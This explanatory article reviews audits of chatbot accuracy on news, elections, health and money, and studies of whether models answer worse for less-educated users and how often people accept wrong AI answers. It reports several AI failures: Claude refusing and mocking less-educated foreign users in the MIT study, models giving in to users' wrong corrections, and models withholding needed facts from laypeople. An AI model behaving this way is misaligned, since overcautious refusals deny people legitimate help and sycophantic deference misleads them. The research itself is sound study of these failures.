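Oumi ran the test in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and again in early 2026, when Gemini 3 did. Accuracy rose, with about 91% of the later overviews containing the right answer, but unsupported claims became more common. Only 39% of the later overviews were both right and fully supported by the pages they cited. Oumi defines "trustworthy" as meeting both conditions, so 61% of the later overviews fail its definition, although its headline figure for untrustworthy overviews is 50%.

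An overview counts as correct if it contains the right answer to the question, even if it also says something false about something else. It counts as fully supported only if every claim it makes has backing. At least 9% of overviews therefore contain a false statement, because that share gave a wrong answer, while the 61% includes many overviews in which everything is true.

The cited passages supported 67% of individual claims. If claims were supported independently of one another, an overview with five claims would be fully supported only 0.67⁵ ≈ 13% of the time. At least 39% of overviews were fully supported, so either most overviews are very short or the unsupported claims are concentrated in some overviews.

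Oumi's test shows that a user who follows an overview's links to the highlighted passages will often not find the claim there. Oumi calls these unsupported claims hallucinations, but the test can't show that Gemini made them up, because Google doesn't disclose what text it gives the model. As Oumi concedes, Gemini may have used another part of a cited page, or a page that the overview doesn't list. The test also leaves out overviews whose links don't lead to a specific passage, and their claims may be supported more or less often.

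#### How far to believe a model grader

Readers of the study objected that one AI was judging another. A grader's mistakes can distort an error rate badly, especially if errors are rare. Let *f* be the true share of faulty claims, *s* the share of faulty claims that the grader catches, and *e* the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. The grader then reports

reported share = f × s + (1 − f) × e.

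Suppose that 2% of claims are faulty and that the grader catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It reports 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. Yet it makes the right judgment on about 95% of the claims, so its agreement with careful human judges would look excellent. When errors are rare, the false-alarm rate *e* matters more than overall agreement. Auditors who measure *s* and *e* by hand on a sample can correct for both:

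f = (reported share − e) / (s − e).

Oumi took this approach, checking a small sample by hand and using the graders' error rates to adjust its estimates. On 25 overviews with correct answers, its claim checker had a false-positive rate of 0% and a false-negative rate of about 3%. Error rates that low could not explain a finding that a third of all claims lack support. But 25 overviews are few, and the checker may do worse on overviews with wrong answers. Oumi also names GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, so it is unclear which model graded correctness.

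A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA's questions don't resemble what people search for and that its answer key contains errors. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected set, which is about a quarter of the size. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 3 percentage points, which suggests that errors in the key explain at most a few points of the 9%. The reply doesn't address whether the questions resemble real searches. Both sets consist of the same kind of hard factual question, so similar scores on both are little evidence of accuracy on searches for opening hours or symptoms.

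NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard tested chatbots and the AI summaries above search results on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries did worse than the chatbots.

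### Answers that change from day to day

Most auditors ask each question once, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the chatbots' answers with their own benchmark answers and scored them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots were apparently Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five named in an October 2026 news story, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

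On many questions the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. Chatbots repeatedly made subtler mistakes, such as presenting old figures or policies as current, which can matter to people's rights and benefits. Several also applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to the whole country, although England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland often have different rules. A few answers changed in substance over the ten weeks, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

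Auditors have to repeat questions to learn whether a chatbot makes the same errors each time. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time might give the same wrong answer every day to a tenth of the questions, or it might answer every question correctly nine days out of ten. An audit that asks each question once would score it at about 90% in either case. The difference matters to the woman with the grant form. If the answer varies, she may discover the problem by asking again on another day, because "Wednesday" after "Friday" is a reason to look at the official notice. If the chatbot always replies "Friday", asking again only makes her more confident in the wrong answer.

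Results also depend on whether the questions involve misinformation. In a separate check, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, even after the charity had published articles about the claims. This is consistent with the better results on civic questions, because voter ID rules appear on official websites that a chatbot can find, whereas a new rumor may have many pages that spread it and few that refute it.

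### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

In autumn 2026, several organizations tested chatbots on questions such as when to register to vote, where a wrong date would be an error like the wrong date for the grant. The largest test was for Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by the nonprofit's founder (Gardner, 2026), presents interim results from 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The consultants Dewey Digital took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

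In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9% of the answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates and policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, or 10.9% counting misleading claims.

Error rates varied more by product than by question. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample had equal numbers of answers from all seven products, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Few users therefore faced the overall rate of 13.9%. Claude users faced more than twice that rate, and most users of Google's products probably faced about half of it.

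NPR published the results on 2 November, the day before the election, in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the story and the companies' replies. In one error, the registration deadlines Claude gave for a Michigan congressional district were later than the real ones.

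Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used the developer interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit said that an internal check had found the responses from the two comparable. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to a different experiment in the same story, in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates. The company argued that NPR had set out to elicit a particular response and that the test did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This objection does not apply to the questions about voting rules, which the researchers had taken from real searches.

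Anthropic's point is fair, since an audit should test what the public uses, and the nonprofit was checking its own work. But the finding has some outside support, because Claude also scored far below ChatGPT on accuracy in NewsBench. This is surprising, as Anthropic's models lead the closed-book test AA-Omniscience. The products in the audits may have run other Claude models, and recalling a fact from training is a different task from finding the current rule on the web.

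Anthropic had also tested its models on the midterms, using more than 600 prompts about candidates, dates and procedures. Its *Election safeguards update* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. The company took this as evidence that users consistently reach up-to-date information, but these rates measure only how often the models searched, not whether they found a correct page or read it properly.

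Web searches can also lead chatbots to inaccurate pages. For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that was not on the ballot, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Such errors often came from inaccurate websites that also seemed to be AI-generated. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to give the address's congressional district.

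*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports another study, which found that nearly a third of the voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. Within about two months, tests of chatbots on the same election produced figures of 6%, 14%, nearly a third and 48%. These figures are compatible because the tests counted different problems. An answer that omits the need to register is incomplete but contains no false statement, and a guide that never names the district leaves a gap that the reader can see.

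Starting in September, the nonprofit also asked four of its questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Gardner reports that 32% of the Spanish replies about voting were a refusal, a technical error or no answer. When the nonprofit asked these questions in English, the share was 14%. Where a Spanish answer cited an official source, the link led to a page in Spanish only 15% of the time, which limits its use to readers who don't know English. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found a similar tilt toward English in six chatbots' answers about the news. Nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, although five of the six BBC regional services in that audit publish in other languages.

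### Health and money

In *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, an Irish Times article, Houston (2026) reports that a fifth of the medical answers in an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". The label applies to a whole answer, so the figure is not a count of false claims. A long answer can be spoiled by one dangerous sentence even if the rest is accurate, and an answer can contain several small errors about history or terminology that may not harm a patient. The figure is more like the 5.9% of voting answers that could mislead a voter than the 13.9% with any wrong fact, though the subject and the criterion differ.

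*Can you trust AI?*, by the British consumer organization Which?, tested AI tools on money and consumer rights. Perplexity scored highest. TechRound lists the other scores as 70% for Google's AI Overviews, 69% for Gemini, 68% for Copilot, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI. These scores are for overall quality, so ChatGPT's 64% does not mean that 36% of its answers were false.

One question deliberately misstated the annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, as £25,000 when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure, and their guidance could have led a saver to break the tax rules. A closed-book test of neutral questions would not reveal this kind of error, in which a chatbot fails to correct a user's false belief. Such errors must be common in practice, because people often ask chatbots about things they only half understand.

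The chatbots also made mistakes on questions that contained no trap. In its press release, Which? reports that Copilot said passengers get a full refund whenever a flight is cancelled or delayed, but a full refund is not always due. ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, but the requirement applies only to people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. Copilot's error could cost a passenger money, while someone who believed ChatGPT would pay for a policy that may be worth having anyway.

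### The questions people really ask

Google's complaint about SimpleQA and OpenAI's complaint about NPR's experiment both rest on the fact that an error rate applies only to the questions tested, and outsiders can't see what millions of people type. The voting and news audits used search suggestions and audience queries, which are a reasonable substitute. But people write longer messages to chatbots than to search engines, and they add follow-up questions and personal details.

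To get from audits of single subjects to the error rate of a product, one would weight each subject by its share of use:

overall rate = (share of subject 1 × its error rate) + (share of subject 2 × its error rate) + …

If 1% of all questions were about voting rules, and a product answered 14% of those and 2% of all others incorrectly, its overall error rate would be 0.14% + 1.98% = 2.12%. A product can therefore have a low overall error rate and still be unreliable for looking up a voting deadline.

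Developers hold the records that could supply the weights, and Anthropic disclosed one of them in reply to NPR. Bot Mutiny reports that in a sample from late September 2026, about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude, or one in 10,000, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. The figure covers voting advice, not questions about registration or polling places, and it measures exposure without giving an error rate.

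A developer could estimate the error rate directly by sampling real conversations, splitting the replies into claims and having a grader model with web access check each one. This would avoid the problem of artificial questions, but the result would depend heavily on the grader's accuracy. Everyday questions are easier than test questions, so real errors should be rarer, and false alarms would then make up a larger share of the errors the grader reports. A developer that publishes a rate from its own traffic should therefore also publish how often human checkers reject the errors its grader reports, not just how often they agree with the grader overall.

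### What each percentage counts

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | 45% | Any serious issue, including missing links | News answers from four assistants, mid-2025 |
| EBU | 17% | A factual error that could mislead | The same answers |
| Forum AI | 30% | Any factual error, however small | News answers from chatbots, 2026 |
| Oumi | 9% | A wrong answer to the question asked | AI Overviews on SimpleQA questions, early 2026 |
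| Oumi | 61% | A wrong answer or any unsupported claim | The same overviews |
| Oumi | 33% | Lack of support in the cited passages | Single claims in overviews |
| Gardner | 14% | An outdated or inaccurate fact | Answers about how to vote, October 2026 |
| Gardner | 6% | An error that could mislead a voter | The same answers |
| Nix | Nearly a third | Incomplete or outdated information | Voting answers from three chatbots |
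| Schaul and Duncan | 48% | Failure to state the congressional district | Attempts for addresses across the US |
| Houston | 20% | A "highly problematic" answer | Medical answers from five chatbots |

An average of these numbers would be meaningless. Some are percentages of answers, and one is a percentage of individual claims. Some include true statements with poor citations, and others include omissions. Even one set of answers can produce very different percentages, depending on which problems are counted. Of the 2,709 news answers in the broadcasters' audit, 17% had a serious factual error, 31% had a serious sourcing problem, 45% had a serious issue of any kind, and 81% had an issue of any severity. Averaging these four percentages would count many of the same answers more than once.

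The figures that count misleading errors of fact are 17% for news in 2025 and 6% for voting rules in 2026, but the gap may reflect newer products, easier questions or different judges. The voting test is the closest match for someone who wants to know a deadline, because it used ordinary search questions about dates and procedures and included recent products. In that test, the chance of a wrong or outdated fact was about one in seven on average, one in three for the worst product and probably below one in ten for several others.

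## Whether models answer less accurately when users seem less educated

Auditors usually send a chatbot a question without any information about the user, so the error rates they report don't show whether the answers depend on who is asking. Real users give clues to their schooling through their spelling, vocabulary and grammar, and ChatGPT and other assistants can also keep notes on what users told them in earlier conversations. If models answer less accurately when a user seems less educated, people with less schooling will receive more false statements, however carefully they judge the answers.

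### The MIT study

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put short first-person biographies before multiple-choice questions and counted how often three models chose the right answer. They first posted the study in 2024 and tested models from that time: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta.

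GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies after being asked to describe someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", with "and speaks poor English" added to the request for non-native speakers. The models answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, both with a biography and, as a control, without one. A reply that chose none of the options counted as a refusal.

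On TruthfulQA, Claude, Llama and GPT-4 all scored lower for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the control condition. On SciQ, Claude did clearly worse for less educated users, while Llama did clearly worse only for less educated users who were also non-native speakers. GPT-4's small drop on SciQ could have been due to chance. Accuracy dropped most for the user who was both less educated and a non-native speaker.

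To isolate the effect of education, Poole-Dayan and colleagues then wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in schooling, one pair for an American and one for an Iranian.

| Right answers (%) | No biography | Educated American | Educated Iranian | Less educated American | Less educated Iranian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
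| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78 | 77 | 77 | 74 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 96 | 94 | 95 | 92 | 69 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 89 | 67 | 77 | 74 | 66 |

Only Claude's results fit the study's title well. On SciQ, it scored 2 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated American, and slightly higher for the educated Iranian than for the educated American. If the effects of schooling and country added up, it would have scored about 92% for the less educated Iranian, but it scored 69%. GPT-4's accuracy hardly varied. Llama lost at least 12 points on SciQ with every biography, and it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. Irrelevant text may have lowered its accuracy, whatever the text said about schooling. Personal details can lower accuracy for other reasons too. In a simulation in *When Personalization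 Misleads* (2026), small models standing in for users learned facts 10.5% less accurately, on average, from models with a user's history than from models without one.

The wording of a biography also affected scores a great deal. For a comparison of countries, Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted real biographies of doctoral students. With these biographies, Llama scored 89% to 90% on SciQ for educated Americans, more than 20 points above its score for the educated American in the table. A further set of less educated biographies lowered all three models' SciQ scores, by 2 to 3 points for GPT-4 and by 3 to 16 for Claude. This supports an effect of schooling, but GPT-4 had adapted these biographies from one country to the next, so they are not independent tests.

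Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of the control questions. The rate was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners, so neither trait alone raised it much. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of questions from every group. About 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Claude also declined to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia about nuclear power, anatomy, the September 11 attacks and other subjects, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users. In one refusal reported in the 2024 version of the paper by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude told a user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

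A refusal counts against a model's accuracy even though it isn't a false statement. Across the five biographies of less educated Iranian and Chinese users, Claude's accuracy averaged about 11 percentage points below the control. Its refusal rate for less educated foreign users was about 7 points above the control. These two groups of users may not be exactly the same, but refusals probably explain more than half of the drop in accuracy.

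Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training models on human ratings may be part of the cause. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and models may learn to withhold answers from people they could mislead. The study did not test either explanation.

No one with little schooling took part in the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that a model asked to portray a "very uneducated" person tends to produce a caricature. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but the researchers defend the design by noting that ChatGPT's memory can give a model similar details about a user. Multiple-choice questions also miss most of the problems that can occur in a long reply, and developers have since replaced all three models.

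### Tests on newer models

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested how a model's saved notes about a user affect its answers. The test covered five inexpensive recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models answered questions about 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three facts that the user needed to know. In some runs, the model had notes saying that the user had left school at 15 or spoke English as a second language.

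A note saying the user left school at 15 had no clear effect on any of the five models. A note saying the user spoke English as a second language had its largest effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose share of answers missing a needed fact rose by 8 percentage points. Cahyono had predicted rises of at least 10 points for two of the models. Each model answered each question only once with these notes, so the test could have missed an effect of a few points. It also counted omissions, not false statements.

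Other notes had much larger effects. The note "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of Gemini's answers that missed a needed fact from 16% to 64%, and Claude Haiku's from 4% to 14%. A note that the user was anxious and "not good with numbers" raised that share by 7 to 12 percentage points in three models, compared with irrelevant notes. With that note in memory, DeepSeek advised someone buying a house near a river without mentioning that flood insurance usually starts only after 30 days. Cahyono didn't test whether people with less schooling make such remarks more often, but if they do, they could get less complete answers even from models that don't react to schooling itself.

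Models can also respond differently depending on the user's occupation. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes models that gave a doctor a schedule for tapering off a drug but refused to give it to a patient. When the right action conflicted with their safety training, the models recommended it to laypeople 13 percentage points less often than to physicians.

### How people write

Most people don't tell a model how educated they are, so it can only infer this from how they write. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned 60 low-risk health questions into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese. Half used accurate medical terms and a clear structure, as a person with high health literacy might, and half asked the same questions in vaguer, less technical language. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, left slightly more out of their answers to the less technical prompts, a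 difference of about 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 of the answers for factual errors and found none. When a random sample of *n* answers contains no errors, the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 3/*n*, which here is 3/230 ≈ 1.3%. The questions were so easy that the rate of false statements could hardly have varied with how educated the user seemed.

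Dialect has a small effect on accuracy. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a program to rewrite test questions in six varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They report drops in accuracy of up to about 20%, but only on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard American English. Scores on those questions can only fall, even if the rewording just changes which questions a weak model guesses right.

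Google's small Gemma 2B lost 22 points on a subset of MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, when the questions were in Singaporean English. But its accuracy on all the reworded questions was 34%, the same as in standard English. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the three models, did worse in all 18 comparisons, though by about 3 points or less in 17 of them. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) also reports lower accuracy for questions in African American English.

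For writing tasks such as summaries and stories, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real requests by Chinese speakers into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 34 open-weight models a sample of 5,000 requests, and another model graded the responses for overall quality out of five. When a request scored one point higher on one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, the response scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Going from the worst to the best level on one aspect would therefore gain 0.12 to 0.42 points, compared with about 0.21 for a model ten times larger. Because the grades were for overall quality, they don't show whether less fluent requests led to more false statements.

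Stating an identity can have the opposite effect from writing in a dialect associated with it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open-weight models for one-sentence replies on sensitive topics such as race and religion. Refusals rose when the user claimed to be Black, but fell to nearly zero when the request was in African American English. Replies to the dialect requests were also slightly closer to the Wikipedia reference text. The experiment didn't vary education, but it gives reason to doubt that the MIT results apply to users whose level of education shows only in their writing.

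### When the user objects

A model's guess about a user's education can also affect how it responds after its first answer. The 2026 experiment *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* used Llama-2-13b-chat, an older and weaker model than any in the MIT study. Researchers had already found patterns in the model's internal activity that track this guess. The experimenter strengthened or reversed these patterns to make the model treat the same user as educated or uneducated.

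Each of 1,000 conversations began with a school arithmetic problem that the model had answered correctly. The user then insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. In a follow-up, the model's answer was wrong and the user's correction was right.

| Model's estimate of the user | Accepted a wrong correction | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62% | 86% |
| Educated | 97% | 99.5% |
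| Uneducated | 39% | 64% |

An equally large change in a random direction made almost no difference, so the direction of the change mattered and not just its size.

The model was poor at telling right corrections from wrong ones in every condition, and was worst with users it took to be educated. It accepted their right corrections 2.5 percentage points more often than their wrong ones. For users it took to be uneducated, the gap was 25 points, about the same as with no alteration.

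A reader of the experiment argued that deferring to someone who probably knows better is sensible. Whether it is depends on how often the user is right. If a share *r* of corrections are right, the model ends with the right answer in

0.995r + 0.03(1 − r)

of the disputes with users it takes to be educated, and in

0.64r + 0.61(1 − r)

of those with users it takes to be uneducated. The two are equal at r ≈ 0.62. When more than about 62% of corrections are right, the user taken to be educated ends up with the right answer more often, and below that the other user does. But the problems were arithmetic, which a model can simply check, and then it would have no need to guess who is likelier to be right.

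Seeming educated helped users in the MIT study, but here it made the model more likely to abandon a right answer. The two results are compatible because Poole-Dayan and colleagues recorded only the first answer, before any objection. A model could give less educated users worse first answers and still give in more readily when educated users insist on a mistake. Less educated users would then get a false answer or none, and may also fail to get the model's errors corrected, while educated users would have their own errors confirmed. If a chatbot that behaved like this model wrongly said that grant applications close on Friday, and the user objected that they close on Wednesday, it would reject the correction 36% of the time if it took the user to be uneducated and almost never if it took the user to be educated.

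Altering a model's internal activity may push its estimate further than any real conversation would, so 97% should not be read as a rate for educated users. Tests that state the user's expertise in words have had conflicting results, and expertise in a subject is different from schooling. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4% for any model. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, found that seven models, including GPT-5.4, gave way more often to users who seemed expert. GPT-5.4 gave way in only 7% to 20% of cases, depending on the subject, so newer models may give way much less often than Llama 2.

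### What would settle the question

None of these experiments compared the answers that real people with different levels of schooling get from a current chatbot. A good test would give people whose level of education the researchers know the same tasks, such as finding out when applications for a grant close. Each person would ask in their own words, from their own account, with the chatbot's memory switched on.

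The researchers would then send the same messages from new accounts without memory, along with versions rewritten in standard English that ask for the same thing. If the gap disappeared without memory, the stored notes would be the cause; if it disappeared only after rewriting, the wording would be. If it remained after both changes, that would suggest the groups had asked for different things or used different products, such as one group relying more on free versions with weaker models.

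To test whether models answer less accurately when users seem less educated, graders who don't know who asked each question would need to count false claims, omissions and refusals separately. Researchers would need about 2,500 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-answer rates of 6% and 8% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if each person contributed several answers.

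## How often people accept a wrong answer from AI

Records of real conversations rarely show whether a user believed a wrong answer, so researchers run experiments in which they plant the errors themselves.

In most of these experiments, participants answer questions with known answers. Some work alone, while others can see an AI's answer, which researchers randomly set to be right or wrong for each question. Researchers then measure what share of the wrong answers participants adopt (the acceptance rate) and how far their accuracy falls below that of people who worked alone.

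### Four out of five wrong answers

The most widely quoted acceptance rate, 80%, comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which used seven short puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

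In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved the puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest had a chat window running GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
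| Followed the AI, if they opened the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly, whether or not they opened it | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 80% covers only the puzzles where participants opened the chat. They opened the chat and followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where the AI was set to be wrong (0.528 × 0.798).

The number of people whom the AI actually misled is smaller still. Accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points when the AI was wrong. If an unopened chat window had no effect, the whole fall came from the 52.8% of cases in which participants opened it, and among those cases accuracy fell by

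14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

Participants adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they read, but only about 27 of those 80 replaced a right answer. In most of the other cases, the participant would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway, often with the same tempting answer as the chatbot.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Average confidence was 65% among those who worked alone and 77% among those with the chatbot, although half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident.

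Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data show that people adopted the answers, but not that they did so with minimal scrutiny, because a participant who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully and finds it convincing counts the same as one who copies the answer without reading the explanation.

#### Time limits, pay and feedback

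In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy but hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers, which was 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each question they got right, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They followed 58% of the AI's wrong answers, while the other half followed 80%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just less trusting of the AI.

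The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Feedback may matter more, since it reveals that the chatbot makes mistakes. Outside a laboratory, feedback often comes too late. For example, if a chatbot tells a woman that grant applications close on Friday, she may discover the mistake only on Thursday evening, when the form is no longer available.

#### Who follows wrong answers

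Shaw and Nave also measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with a two-minute test of 13 questions. In the first experiment, people who scored higher followed wrong answers less often, and people who trusted AI more followed them more often.

Fluid intelligence and trust had large effects on whether people followed a wrong answer. A score one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence multiplied the odds of following it by 0.23, while one standard deviation more trust multiplied them by 3.47. For someone with an 80% chance of following a wrong answer (odds of 4 to 1), the higher intelligence score would lower that chance to about 48%, and the greater trust would raise it to about 93%. Both estimates are rough because the AI group had only 238 people.

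In the second experiment, fluid intelligence did not predict how often people followed the AI, but that analysis apparently combined right and wrong advice. Someone who followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones could therefore have had an average overall rate. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, people with higher fluid intelligence scores were again better at resisting wrong answers.

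This finding may not extend far beyond puzzles. Someone who can work out that the ball costs 5 cents has a reason to reject "10 cents". But to know that a grant deadline is Wednesday and not Friday, they have to look it up or remember it.

The link with trust is also hard to interpret, because participants rated their trust in AI after the puzzles. Trust may have led people to follow the chatbot, or following it may have led them to report more trust.

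### Giving up "I don't know"

Outside experiments, people can also admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

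The researchers asked about details that people rarely write about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get nearly all of them wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask it. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the last three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to each question, much as an AI Overview appears above search results. Each number of wrong answers below is 100 minus the sum of the other two rows.

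| Out of 100 questions | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 27 | 7 | 27 | 14 |
| "I don't know" | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |
| Wrong | 38 | 92 | 34 | 79 |

Among unpaid participants, the AI's advice added 54 wrong answers per 100 questions. On balance, 34 of these replaced an "I don't know" and 20 replaced a right answer. In the three experiments that recorded accuracy, unpaid participants answered correctly 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it.

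Paying participants for accuracy helped only a little. In the final experiment, it raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 7% to 14%, which was still about half the share for people without AI. When participants had to request the advice, those paid for accuracy requested it less often, for example on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. In the last two experiments, pay made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI, so it probably helped by making people ignore the advice more often.

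Paid participants who saw the advice were right on 14% of the questions and wrong on 79%. Under these rules, that comes to an average loss of 39 cents over six questions. Participants who did not see it would have lost about 4 cents.

The payments work like the scoring rule that takes away one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises participants' expected earnings only if they are more than 50% sure. In the one experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with access to AI rated theirs at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 without it. Answering was the right choice given how sure they felt, so most of those with AI were probably overconfident rather than reckless.

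Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this behavior wasn't sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants received no feedback, so they didn't know that, and most people have seen chatbots answer questions about films correctly. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got most of these six questions right when the researchers tried them, though all three gave the wrong answer when asked which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The experiments show how much damage an unreliable source does when people think it is reliable, but not that people would keep following it after learning how often it fails. Marcoccia and colleagues say they have not tested advice that is usually right.

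### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, and many add links. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy overall |
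|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When shown only Theta's answers, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because most people get these questions wrong without help.

Comparing the rows is more informative. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong.

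Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

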